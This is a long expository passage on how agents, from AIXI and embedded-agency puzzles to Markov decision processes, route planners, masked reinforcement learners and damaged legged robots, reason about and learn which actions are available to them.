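An agent may also lose all its options at once. Researchers have studied this possibility using AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step $m$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step $k$ as

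$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, and $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$ that a universal computer $U$ runs. The formula alternates between averaging over what AIXI might observe and choosing the best action given that observation, just as the cyclist phones before she chooses an inn. But every "max" ranges over the same set of actions, so the formula assumes that AIXI will have a working output at every step and will always use it in the best way.

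Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such an agent would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". As quoted in *Anvil Problem*, he thinks it would do so because it can't conceive that an outside event could change its computation. *The Problem with AIXI* adds that AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor that monitors its memory cells and still be sure that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories.

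Hutter suggests that a human could watch AIXI and reduce its reward as soon as it started to lift the anvil. This might work for anvils, but the human would have to recognise every such danger in time, since punishing AIXI after the anvil has landed would not help. It is also unclear whether AIXI would drop the anvil, because an agent that doesn't know an act is dangerous may still have no reason to perform it. Any learner, including a human, can also be ignorant of a danger it has never met.

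### Agents inside their environments

The anvil objection is an instance of the broader criticism that AIXI stands outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, and nothing in the game can affect his brain. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as everything else, is smaller than her environment, and has no well-defined inputs and outputs. They call agents like Emmy "embedded".

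An embedded agent can have trouble even with options that are clearly available. Suppose it can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it assigns probability zero to taking the $5. Probabilities conditional on taking the $5 are then undefined, because they involve dividing by zero, so the agent can't use Jeffrey's formula to compare the two options.

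An agent that instead searches for proofs about how much each choice would pay can go wrong in a more surprising way. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the claim "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing."

1. If the agent could prove this claim, it would eventually find the proof and take the $5.
2. The claim would then be true. Its first half would be correct, and its second half would count as true in logic because the agent doesn't take the $10.
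3. So if the claim is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this conditional.
4. According to Löb's theorem, whenever a system of this kind can prove that a claim is true if provable, it can prove the claim itself.

The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, if it searches long enough. Schwarz's robot avoids this because its database contains nothing about what leads it to choose a command, so it can't use facts about its own program to predict which one it will choose.

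### Death as a state with no way out

AIXI can represent its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that there is no next observation, in which case AIXI can take no further actions. For example, if the probabilities add up to 0.9, AIXI assigns a 10% chance to dying at that step.

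They prove that an agent which maximises reward will behave exactly as if it could enter a "death-state", where it makes the same observation forever and gets a reward of 0, whatever it does. The loss of all options can then be treated as an effect, and the model can still include actions after death, since none of them makes any difference.

But the result depends on where zero is on the reward scale, as it did when Pollock tried multiplying values by the probability of being able to act. Suppose an agent knows its environment and expects an average reward of 0.3 per step if it stays alive. Death is worth 0, so the agent avoids it. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.7 per step and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. They can prevent this by including the death-state explicitly and subtracting 1 from its reward too.

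AIXI also has trouble learning how likely it is to die. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that its environment is safe or that it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. If it survives 20 steps, its credence in the dangerous environment falls from 0.5 to about 0.11, because it would survive that long there only 12% of the time. This reasoning is sound, but AIXI can only gain evidence that it is safe, because it learns nothing from dying. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk from the actions it actually takes tends to zero, however dangerous they are. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it gains no evidence that they are safe if it never takes them.

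This answers the claim that AIXI can't represent its own destruction, but an anvil might instead damage AIXI so that it still receives observations and chooses actions, but chooses them badly. AIXI's formula assumes that it will always choose the best action, which is the same mistake Professor Procrastinate would make if he took it for granted that he would write the review. AIXI could represent the damage as a change in the environment after which its outputs have no effect, as Schwarz's robot does with a cut wire. But it would have to learn about the danger before the anvil hit it, perhaps by watching what happens to other machines.

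*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines versions of AIXI that are less separate from their environments. One existing version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as the world, so it can predict its later choices instead of assuming they will be the best ones. Another, reflective AIXI, can consider environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. The original AIXI can't, because its hypotheses don't include an environment containing a second AIXI (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025).

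Wyeth and Hutter's own version, "joint AIXI", uses a single probability distribution to predict both its actions and its observations. They prove that its predictions can fail even in a trivial environment that copies each action back to it. This happens when an adversary picks the sequence of actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. If they rescale the distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment that never stops sending observations. But the rescaling also removes the shortfall from 1 that Martin and colleagues interpret as the probability of death.

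## The cost of computing with uncertain availability

The cyclist choosing among three inns had to consider eight combinations of free and full rooms. Each additional action whose availability is uncertain doubles that number, so 20 such actions give $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible action sets. A naive planner works out what to do with each set in every state it distinguishes. With 100 states, its plan has more than 100 million entries, while a planner whose actions are always available needs 100.

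An agent rarely needs this much computation. The amount depends mainly on whether an action's availability now helps predict which actions will be available later.

### A ranked list instead of a table

A Markov decision process models an agent that repeatedly observes the state of its world and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

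In the standard version, the agent knows what it can do in each state. Let $Q(s,k)$ be the value of taking action $k$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s,k) = r(s,k) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,k)\, V(s') \qquad\qquad V(s) = \max_k Q(s,k)$$

Here $r(s,k)$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, studied a version in which chance selects a set $A$ of available actions each time the agent reaches a state. The agent sees the set and then chooses from it. Only the equation for $V$ changes:

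$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[\max_{k \in A} Q(s,k)\Big]$$

The agent averages the best it could do with each set, as the cyclist did with her inns.

Boutilier and colleagues give a small example of a planner that ignores uncertain availability. In state 1, the agent can stay or go to state 2, and it earns 0.5 either way. In state 2, "Up" earns 1 and "Down" earns nothing, and both lead back to state 1. A planner that assumes Up is always available will keep going to state 2, because it expects to average 0.75 per step. But if Up is available only 20% of the time, the agent averages (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, and it would do better to stay in state 1 and earn 0.5. Going to state 2 is better only if Up is available more than half the time. The agent never attempts an unavailable action, since it sees which actions are available when it arrives, but it overestimates how often Up will be among them.

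The new equation still contains an average over a million sets, but the plan can be short. What the agent gets from an action depends on the state and the action, not on which other actions were available. So if one action is better than another in one set, it is better in every set that contains both. The agent can rank its 20 actions once for each state and always take the highest-ranked one that is available. Boutilier and colleagues prove that such a ranking is optimal in their model. With 100 states, the plan has 2,000 entries instead of 100 million.

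The proof assumes that the available set depends only on the current state and not on what was available earlier. It doesn't assume that the actions are available independently of one another. That further assumption makes the values quick to calculate. If the action ranked $i$-th has the value $Q_i$ and is available with probability $\rho_i$, then

$$V(s) = \rho_1 Q_1 + (1-\rho_1)\rho_2 Q_2 + (1-\rho_1)(1-\rho_2)\rho_3 Q_3 + \dots$$

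The planner only has to sort the actions and go down the list once, which takes little longer than ordinary planning.

Several actions may instead tend to become unavailable together, as when one advertiser's budget runs out and all its advertisements disappear. A ranking is still optimal, but this formula no longer gives the right values, so the planner may rank the actions wrongly. It can estimate the values from a sample of action sets. The required sample size grows only polynomially with the number of actions, but the result is approximate.

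Correlation over time is a bigger problem, because there may be no single best ranking. Suppose a hiker can take a river road to a ferry, which is worth 10 if the ferry is running and 0 if it isn't, or a hill road worth 6. There is also a footbridge, worth only 4, which closes when the river floods. If the footbridge is open, the ferry has a 90% chance of running, so the river road is worth 9 and she should take it. If the footbridge is closed, that chance is 20%, so the river road is worth 2 and she should take the hill road. The footbridge's status changes which road she should prefer, even though both roads are open and she would never use the footbridge. Her planner therefore has to treat the set of open routes as part of the state, which in the worst case means handling the million sets again.

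Boutilier and colleagues also tested their method on a road map of the San Francisco Bay Area. They varied the probability that a bridge was open, while each of the other roads was open half the time. The driver could wait at a junction for a fixed penalty. When the bridge was less likely to be open, the best plans spread the driver's journeys over more routes. Plans that assumed every road was open led to longer trips on average.

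### Learning when availability varies

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't need to know these probabilities. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent updates its estimate of an action's value using the reward it received and the best value it could get in the next state. Boutilier and colleagues only restrict that best value to the actions that were actually available in that state. They prove that the estimates converge to the right values, and report using the method with neural networks for commercial-scale advertising and recommendations.

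But convergence can be slow. *Sleeping Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) measures an agent's "regret", the total reward it loses while learning compared with following the best policy. In an ordinary problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ total decisions, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is roughly proportional to $H\sqrt{SAT}$. The paper shows that the agent can match this rate in long runs if it is told at the start of each episode which actions will be available in every state. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the result to short runs. Even if an adversary picks the action sets for each episode from a million possibilities, the paper's bound is only about 4 times as large.

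The cost becomes exponential if the agent sees only the current set and availability depends on the past. Drago and colleagues prove that regret can then be at least of the order of

$$H\sqrt{SAT \cdot 2^{A/2}}$$

With 20 actions, the extra factor makes the regret about 32 times as high, so an agent needs about a thousand times as many decisions to bring its average loss down to the same level. The proof uses a world where each action disappears once the agent has used it. After it has used ten of the 20 actions, the agent could be left with any of 184,756 sets. One of these sets gives it a slightly better chance of a reward, and the agent can find out which only by trying them.

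If availability doesn't depend on the past, Drago and colleagues recover the ordinary rate even when the agent sees only the current set. But their guarantee applies only to long runs, and the required length grows with $2^{2A}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. For 20 actions, that factor is more than a trillion. The algorithm estimates a separate probability for each action set, so the method may require such long runs even if the problem does not. If the agent could assume that each action's availability was independent of the others', it would have only 20 probabilities to estimate per state.

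### Roads that stay closed

In the Bay Area test, the set of open roads changes at random each time the driver returns to a junction. Real closures usually last longer, so a driver who has found a road closed should remember it. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis studied this situation in *Shortest Paths Without a Map* (1991) and called it the Canadian traveller problem. The traveller has a map with the length of every road, but snow may have closed some roads, and she learns whether a road is open only when she reaches one end of it.

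Suppose a woman can walk to town on a main road that is 10 km long and always open, or on a 3 km mountain road that starts 2 km from her house. If the mountain road is open, she walks 5 km. If it is closed, she has to walk back and take the main road, for a total of 14 km. If the probability that it is closed is $q$, the expected distance is $5 + 9q$ km, so she should try the mountain road if $q$ is below 5/9.

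Planning a route is easy when a driver is unsure about only one road. With 20 such roads, she may know that each is open, know that it is closed, or not know yet, which makes $3^{20}$ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Her best route depends on which combination she faces, and it may include a detour just to check whether a road is open.

Researchers have proved that some versions of the problem are computationally hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE. NP-hardness is defined the same way for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-hard or NP-hard problem, and most computer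 scientists think there is none.

| Version of the problem | Proved result |
|---|---|
| An adversary closes any number of the doubtful roads, and the traveller must guarantee a given ratio to the shortest open route | PSPACE-complete |
| An adversary can close at most a fixed number of roads, and the traveller minimises her longest possible journey | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Each road is closed with a known, independent probability, and she minimises the expected length | PSPACE-complete |
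| The same, but the possible routes don't meet between start and destination | Solvable in polynomial time |
| The same separate routes, but she can also pay to check distant roads | NP-hard |

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved the result for an unrestricted adversary, and Bar-Noy and Schieber, in *The Canadian Traveller Problem* (1991), gave the polynomial method for a fixed number of closures. The version with known probabilities stayed open longer. The 1991 paper showed only that it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as certain counting problems. Fried, Shimony and colleagues, in *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (2012), proved that it is PSPACE-complete and that even finding the best first move is PSPACE-hard. The second result matters because a complete plan may be too long to write down, and computing only the next move might have been easier.

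Fried and colleagues begin with a simpler version in which closures can depend on one another. The traveller passes a series of forks. Chance closes one branch at some forks, and she is free to choose at the others. Each branch gives her a view of certain distant roads. Near the end she must choose between two roads, and she can be sure which is open only if she has seen at least one road from every group on a list. The map corresponds to a logical formula of the form "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that...", where chance sets some of the variables and she sets the others. She can always see enough roads if and only if the formula is true, and deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. They then add roads to the map to get the same result with independent closures.

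The problem is still hard in more recent variants. *StochSIPP* (2026) proves that planning a path around moving obstacles is PSPACE-hard, even when the agent knows exactly where the obstacles will be and each uncertain connection is open or closed independently of the others.

The problem is easier when what the traveller learns soon stops mattering. *Route Planning under Uncertainty* (Nikolova and Karger, 2008) gives efficient exact methods for separate routes, and for one-way roads that never lead back to an earlier point, when each road has two possible travel times. If she can never return to a junction, she has no use for what she learned about the roads she didn't take there.

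Guarantees against an adversary can also be weak. According to *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (2023), if at most $k$ roads are closed, the best guarantee for a traveller who doesn't randomise is a journey at most $2k+1$ times as long as the shortest open route. For example, if three of four equally long routes are closed just before the destination, in the worst case she walks along each closed route and back before she takes the open one, and so travels seven times the length of the open route.

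Renaming the traveller's options wouldn't make her problem easier. If her option is "try the mountain road", she can always take it, and the snow affects only what happens next, as in Pollock's rewriting of availability as effects. But she still has to plan for everything she might learn about the roads, so the problem is exactly as hard. The hardness results are therefore no argument for a fixed list of options. They also apply to the worst maps, as the number of doubtful roads grows. A traveller with three doubtful roads has only 27 combinations to consider, since each road may be known to be open, known to be blocked, or still unknown.

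### Conditions that nobody can list

So far the planner has known which actions are in doubt and what could make them unavailable. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in the 1970s that nobody can list every condition for even a simple act. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always think of another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

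An agent can't resolve its uncertainty about which actions are available by checking everything that might prevent them. A potato in the exhaust pipe will stop a car from starting, but a driver who looked for one every morning would also have to look for countless other things, including some she had never thought of. She also wouldn't want to leave the car at home because she hadn't checked.

The usual compromise is to assume that an act is possible until there is a reason to think it isn't. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy discusses the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat for two. The puzzle doesn't mention oars, but anyone who answered that there might not be any would have missed the point. McCarthy proposed a formal rule for this kind of reasoning, called "circumscription". The reasoner concludes that the only things with a certain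 property are those that the known facts show to have it. So if the known facts don't show anything wrong with the boat, the reasoner concludes that nothing is wrong and the boat will work.

Unlike in ordinary logic, new information can invalidate a conclusion here. For example, a reasoner who hears that the boat leaks no longer concludes that it will work. In the 1996 online edition of *Circumscription*, McCarthy describes the conclusions as conjectures that the agent has taken all the relevant facts into account. A program could act on them immediately or first look for facts that might change its plan.

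This also reduces the number of action sets. If the agent has a specific reason to doubt only three of its 20 actions, it has $2^3 = 8$ sets to plan for instead of about a million. But the rule doesn't distinguish a negligible risk from a moderate one. If one rental boat in ten leaks, an agent that has heard nothing about this particular boat might assume it is sound, which would be reckless if the river was cold enough.

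An agent that uses probabilities can deal with this without listing every condition. If the car has failed to start on 3 of the last 1,000 mornings, the driver can give failure a probability of about 0.3%, which covers potatoes in the tailpipe, flat batteries and causes nobody has thought of. Schwarz's robot could do the same with the effects of its motor commands. But an overall failure rate is reliable only while conditions stay roughly the same. If the driver sees children near the car with a sack of potatoes, she needs to know how potatoes can stop it from starting in order to revise her estimate.

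### Masks and penalties

Engineers who train agents for games and robots often know which actions are valid, at least during training. They can hide invalid actions from the agent, which is called *masking*, or let the agent choose them, with either no effect or a penalty.

An agent of this kind is typically a neural network that gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If four actions have equal scores, each gets a probability of 0.25. To mask one of them, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. That action's probability falls to practically zero, and the other three rise to a third each. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the standard learning rule still makes correct updates to the masked policy the agent follows.

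They also compared masks with penalties in a simple strategy game, where a worker earns 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it home. At each step the agent selects a square whose unit should act, and usually only two squares are valid. A random selection is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps, with four runs per setting, and tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for an invalid action. The table gives the average score at the end.

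| Map | Masking | Best of the four penalties | Trained with a mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

With a mask, the agents found their first reward within about 400 steps on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, agents without a mask took between about 8,000 and 17,000 steps. Penalties were also hard to set. With no penalty on that map, the agent selected an invalid square about 90 times and a unit that wasn't its own about 103 times in games of at most 200 steps. With a penalty of 1, it stopped making these mistakes but also stopped exploring, and it scored nothing even on the smallest map.

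These runs were short by later standards, and the mask gave the agent information that the other agents had to discover. The gap was smaller in more recent experiments. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival with 43 actions. Their largest network reached an average score of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, the same network did slightly better without a mask.

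Zabounidis and colleagues also explain why agents without masks learn slowly. The action "descend" works only on a staircase. An agent that hasn't found one yet learns everywhere else that descending is useless, and because it uses the same network in every state, it becomes less likely to descend on staircases too. They prove that under certain conditions the probability of an action $a$ in a state $s^*$ that the agent hasn't reached is at most

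$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ grows with each update that pushes the action down. In Craftax, the probability of descending on a staircase started at 1/43, or 2.3%, and fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1% for over 100 million. Rare actions suffer most, and they are often the ones the agent needs to make progress.

Masks have the opposite weakness. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which deals with factories whose machines break down, points out that a masked action produces no learning signal. The network never learns that the action is invalid, so it depends on the mask. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the true masks after training, the score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón's agents had done much better without their masks. One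 likely reason for the difference is that the Craftax masks also exclude disastrous moves such as walking into lava, so agents trained with them never had to learn to avoid those moves.

The remedy is to train the network to predict which actions are valid as well as to choose among them. With predicted masks, the agent scored 43.2, about the same as the agent that never had masks. With true masks it scored 48.8, better than an agent trained with masks alone. So learning to predict availability helped even when the agent was given the true masks, perhaps because it had to learn what a staircase looks like.

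In theory, a mask is equivalent to an infinite penalty. In *VAM* (2026), which trains a language model to play chess using written lists of permitted moves, the list is a soft constraint when the penalty is finite, and as the penalty grows without limit, the best policy never chooses a move outside the list. But this doesn't show how easily an agent can find that policy. In the strategy game, the largest penalty gave the worst results.

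Masks can also remove actions that are possible. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses one mask in a car paint shop to prevent an agent from storing a car in a full lane or retrieving one from an empty lane. Other masks enforce rules of thumb about which lane to use. If a rule of thumb is wrong, the agent can't discover this, because it can't try the alternative. A designer who uses both kinds of mask should keep them separate, so that actions thought to be unwise aren't treated as impossible.

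### When the cost is worth paying

Representing availability takes the least computation when it changes very rarely or all the time. If a machine is out of order for a week, the planner can delete its actions and plan again with a shorter list. If availability changes at random on every visit, a ranked list of actions is enough. The agent needs more computation between these extremes, when closures last long enough to be worth remembering and it has to discover them for itself.

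It also matters whether the agent can see which actions are available before it chooses. In an example from Drago and colleagues, an agent can take a safe route at a cost of 2, or go at no cost to a gate that is open at each step with probability $p$. If it sees that the gate is closed, it can wait at a cost of 1 per step. If it can't see the gate, it has to keep trying it, and each failed attempt costs 2. The table shows the lowest expected cost.

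| Chance that the gate is open | Agent knows the gate's timetable in advance | Agent sees the gate on arrival | Agent never sees the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The timetable is worth almost nothing to an agent that can see the gate on arrival if the gate is usually open. If the gate is usually closed, the agent does best to take the safe route without going to look, so being able to see the gate on arrival doesn't help, and the timetable is worth 0.56.

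When an agent can't see which actions are available, how much it loses from a failed attempt determines how much effort it should spend on finding out. If failed attempts take no time and lose it nothing, it needs no forecast for its present choice, because it can try actions in order of preference until one works. Suppose instead that a robot can fetch a part from a nearby store, which is worth 10 but may be locked, or from a distant store, which is worth 6 and always open. Finding the nearby store locked subtracts 3 from the value of then going to the distant one. The robot can also ask by radio whether the nearby store is open, which subtracts 1.

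If the store is locked half the time, going there without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (6 − 3) = 6.5, and asking first is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 7, so the robot should ask. If the store is locked only 1% of the time, going without asking is worth 9.93 and asking first is worth 8.96, so the robot should just go. But if trying a locked door would also set off an alarm, with a penalty of 500, going without asking is worth only 4.93 even at 1%, so the robot should ask first.

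## Damage, new abilities and options the agent does not know of

The robot fetching a part knew how to open a store and doubted only whether the door was locked. Schwarz's robot doesn't doubt that it can choose its motor commands, but it has to learn what each one does, and learn this again whenever its body changes. A fixed list of commands is therefore useful only if the robot is good at learning.

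### Learning what a command does

Schwarz suggests letting the robot choose commands at random early in its life and observe the results. It might find that the command X2 tends to raise its left arm, doesn't move its right arm or a nearby table unless they are connected to the left arm, and never pushes the arm through a wall. One success shows only that the robot could raise its arm on that occasion. After many successes, it can generalise that X2 raises the arm under certain conditions. If it knows those conditions hold now, it can infer that it can raise its arm, even if it chooses not to.

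The robot can also generalise from one ability to another. If it has lifted a range of lighter and heavier weights, it can be confident of lifting 18 kg, even if it has never lifted exactly that. Seeing similar robots lift 20 kg is evidence that it can do the same. People can also use the feeling of effort. Someone who finds 20 kg easy to lift has reason to think she could lift 25 kg. Schwarz adds that we have learned this only from experience. The feeling itself does not guarantee that she could lift even 20.1 kg.

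Some philosophers think we can perceive our abilities more directly. A door knob looks graspable, and if a thing is graspable for you only if you can grasp it, then perhaps you can simply see that you can grasp the knob. Schwarz replies with the case of someone who has just had surgery and doesn't know whether she can raise her arms. The knob will look just as graspable whether or not the surgery worked. Let $W$ be "my arm works" and $G$ be "the knob looks graspable". By Bayes' rule,

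$$\frac{P(W \mid G)}{P(\neg W \mid G)} = \frac{P(G \mid W)}{P(G \mid \neg W)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)}$$

If the knob looks the same either way, the first fraction on the right is 1. A patient who was 70% confident before she opened her eyes should still be 70% confident when she sees the knob.

Schwarz says the same about an internal sense of what one's body can do. This claim seems less convincing, because an arm that doesn't work often feels numb or heavy. But such a feeling is evidence of weakness only because the two have gone together in the past, so the patient would still be relying on experience.

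The robot doesn't need experience to know which command it has just issued, or that it could have issued a different one. Schwarz thinks this gives his account an advantage over Barbara Vetter's, on which we learn what we can do largely by doing it and experiencing ourselves as acting. He finds it unclear how such experiences would teach an agent what it must select to perform the act again, or that it can ever do something it doesn't do.

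The robot can discover damage the same way it learned its abilities. Suppose X2 fails to raise a healthy arm 2% of the time, independently each time, and always fails if the arm is broken. The robot begins with a credence of 0.1% that the arm is broken. One failure raises this to about 5%, a second in a row to 71%, and a third to 99%. But if the robot then stops choosing X2, it won't notice when someone repairs the arm.

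### Robots that recover from damage

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its body. It could set the angles of eight joints and sense how far its body tilted. It started with a random movement and generated 15 models of its body that might explain the sensor readings. It then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because the result would help rule out wrong models. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to plan a gait. When the engineers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter, and planned a new gait. It relearned only its body model, and its commands were still target angles for the same eight joints.

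According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a legged robot has since learned a model of its own movement from a single onboard camera, with no prior description of its body. Random movements could further harm a damaged robot, so the method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids them. The robot keeps its normal gait while the program looks for the damage that would best explain the readings from the robot's motion sensor.

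In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) had a six-legged robot adapt to damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot walked, they simulated millions of gaits and stored about 13,000 that differed in how long each leg touched the ground, along with a predicted speed for each. When the damaged robot detects that it has slowed down, it briefly tries a promising gait, measures its speed, and revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeats this until it finds a gait that reaches more than 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

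They ran 40 experiments in each of six conditions. The table gives the speed of a standard hand-designed gait and the median speed of the gaits the robot found.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait the robot found (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
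| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute. The same method worked on a robotic arm with eight joints, which Cully and colleagues damaged in 14 ways. The walking robot's motor commands and library of gaits stayed the same, and it relearned only how well each gait worked. A gait that relies on a missing leg remains in the library with a low score. Knowing what is broken could still save time. When the robot had lost its middle left leg, it could find fast gaits among those that used that leg least, so it could have tried those first if it had known the leg was gone.

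Short trials can also be misleading, because a gait that works for a second may not keep working. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated a six-legged robot that had to continue from whatever position each trial left it in. Kim's method predicts how a gait will perform over many repetitions and uses cautious estimates when those predictions are uncertain. In 108 tasks with lost, broken or locked legs, its final gait scored 0.106 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of a method modelled on Cully and colleagues'. It scored only 0.086 higher than a robot that never changed its gait, so the Cully-style method did slightly worse than not adapting. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, since Kim didn't reproduce the original method and gave the Cully-style version only 24 gaits to choose from.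 Scores after amputations and fractures were low even with Kim's method.

More recent controllers can adapt within seconds because they learned during training how to adapt. For *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one neural network on about 100,000 simulated robots with different bodies. The network sets a target position for every joint, based on the past several seconds. When they locked a knee on a real four-legged robot, it tipped forward at first but was walking on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for 7 to 8 seconds, then began to move by swinging its thighs widely.

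They also locked the wheels of a wheeled robot, which started to walk and went back to rolling when they unlocked the wheels. The robot could probably detect the repair because the network kept sending commands to the wheels. An agent whose designers had masked those commands couldn't have detected it this way. In simulations of ten unfamiliar robots, the network scored 0.96 out of 1. A network with a description of each robot's body but a much shorter memory scored 0.78, so for this task, remembering what the commands had done was more useful than having the description.

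Other teams have reported similar recoveries on real robots. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot with restricted joints in one front leg learned to use that leg as a crutch, while a version that couldn't adapt failed. The robot in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) crossed flat ground on its front legs after the researchers switched off both hind legs. It also crossed rocky ground on three legs.

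Damage can change what a robot's sensor readings mean as well as what its commands do. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) cut, melted and glued a soft robotic wrist that estimates the forces on it from how far it bends. They distinguish 54 kinds of damage to one of its actuators, which gives 26,290 possible conditions with up to three kinds at once, including no damage. They trained a network mainly on actuators with at most one kind of damage. After new damage, their method combines the network's predictions for several typical kinds of damage, giving more weight to those that fit the new data. A few seconds of data reduced the prediction error by 90%.

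These experiments show that a robot with fixed outputs can cope with severe damage by relearning what those outputs do. They don't show whether it would also benefit from estimating which outputs still work, because Cully, Kim and Liu and their colleagues compared their robots with ones that didn't adapt or that adapted differently, not with ones that made such estimates.

### Acts the agent has never thought of

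Relearning the effects of old commands isn't always enough. If a robot picks up a stick, its old commands have new effects, which it can learn. But if an engineer fits a new gripper with its own motor, none of the old commands will run that motor, so the engineer also has to add a command. Designers can prepare for this by including spare outputs. Liu and colleagues' network, for example, has outputs for more joints than most robots have, and each robot uses only those that match its motors. A robot with a spare command would first learn that the command does nothing, so it would have to try it again after getting the gripper.

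The commuter who has never thought of the hire bicycle has a different problem. She already has the muscle commands she needs to ride it, but she has never considered using them that way. Even a short list of commands allows far more sequences than an agent can examine. Ten commands, for example, allow 111,111,110 sequences of one to eight steps.

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) adapted the Markov decision process to agents that know they may have overlooked something. At each step, the agent can take any action it is aware of or a special action called "explore". Exploring leaves the world as it is but may reveal a new action. It can have a downside, such as the time a chess player loses by thinking without finding a better move.

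The chance of success may depend on how long the agent has been looking. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each place she rules out. If she tries actions at random, her chance is the same every time. A mathematician looking for a proof may become less hopeful, because each failure suggests that there is no proof. Let $D(1,t)$ be the probability that search number $t$ succeeds when one action remains undiscovered and all earlier searches have failed. The table shows how likely the action is to remain undiscovered.

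| Chance that search $t$ succeeds | After 10 searches | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
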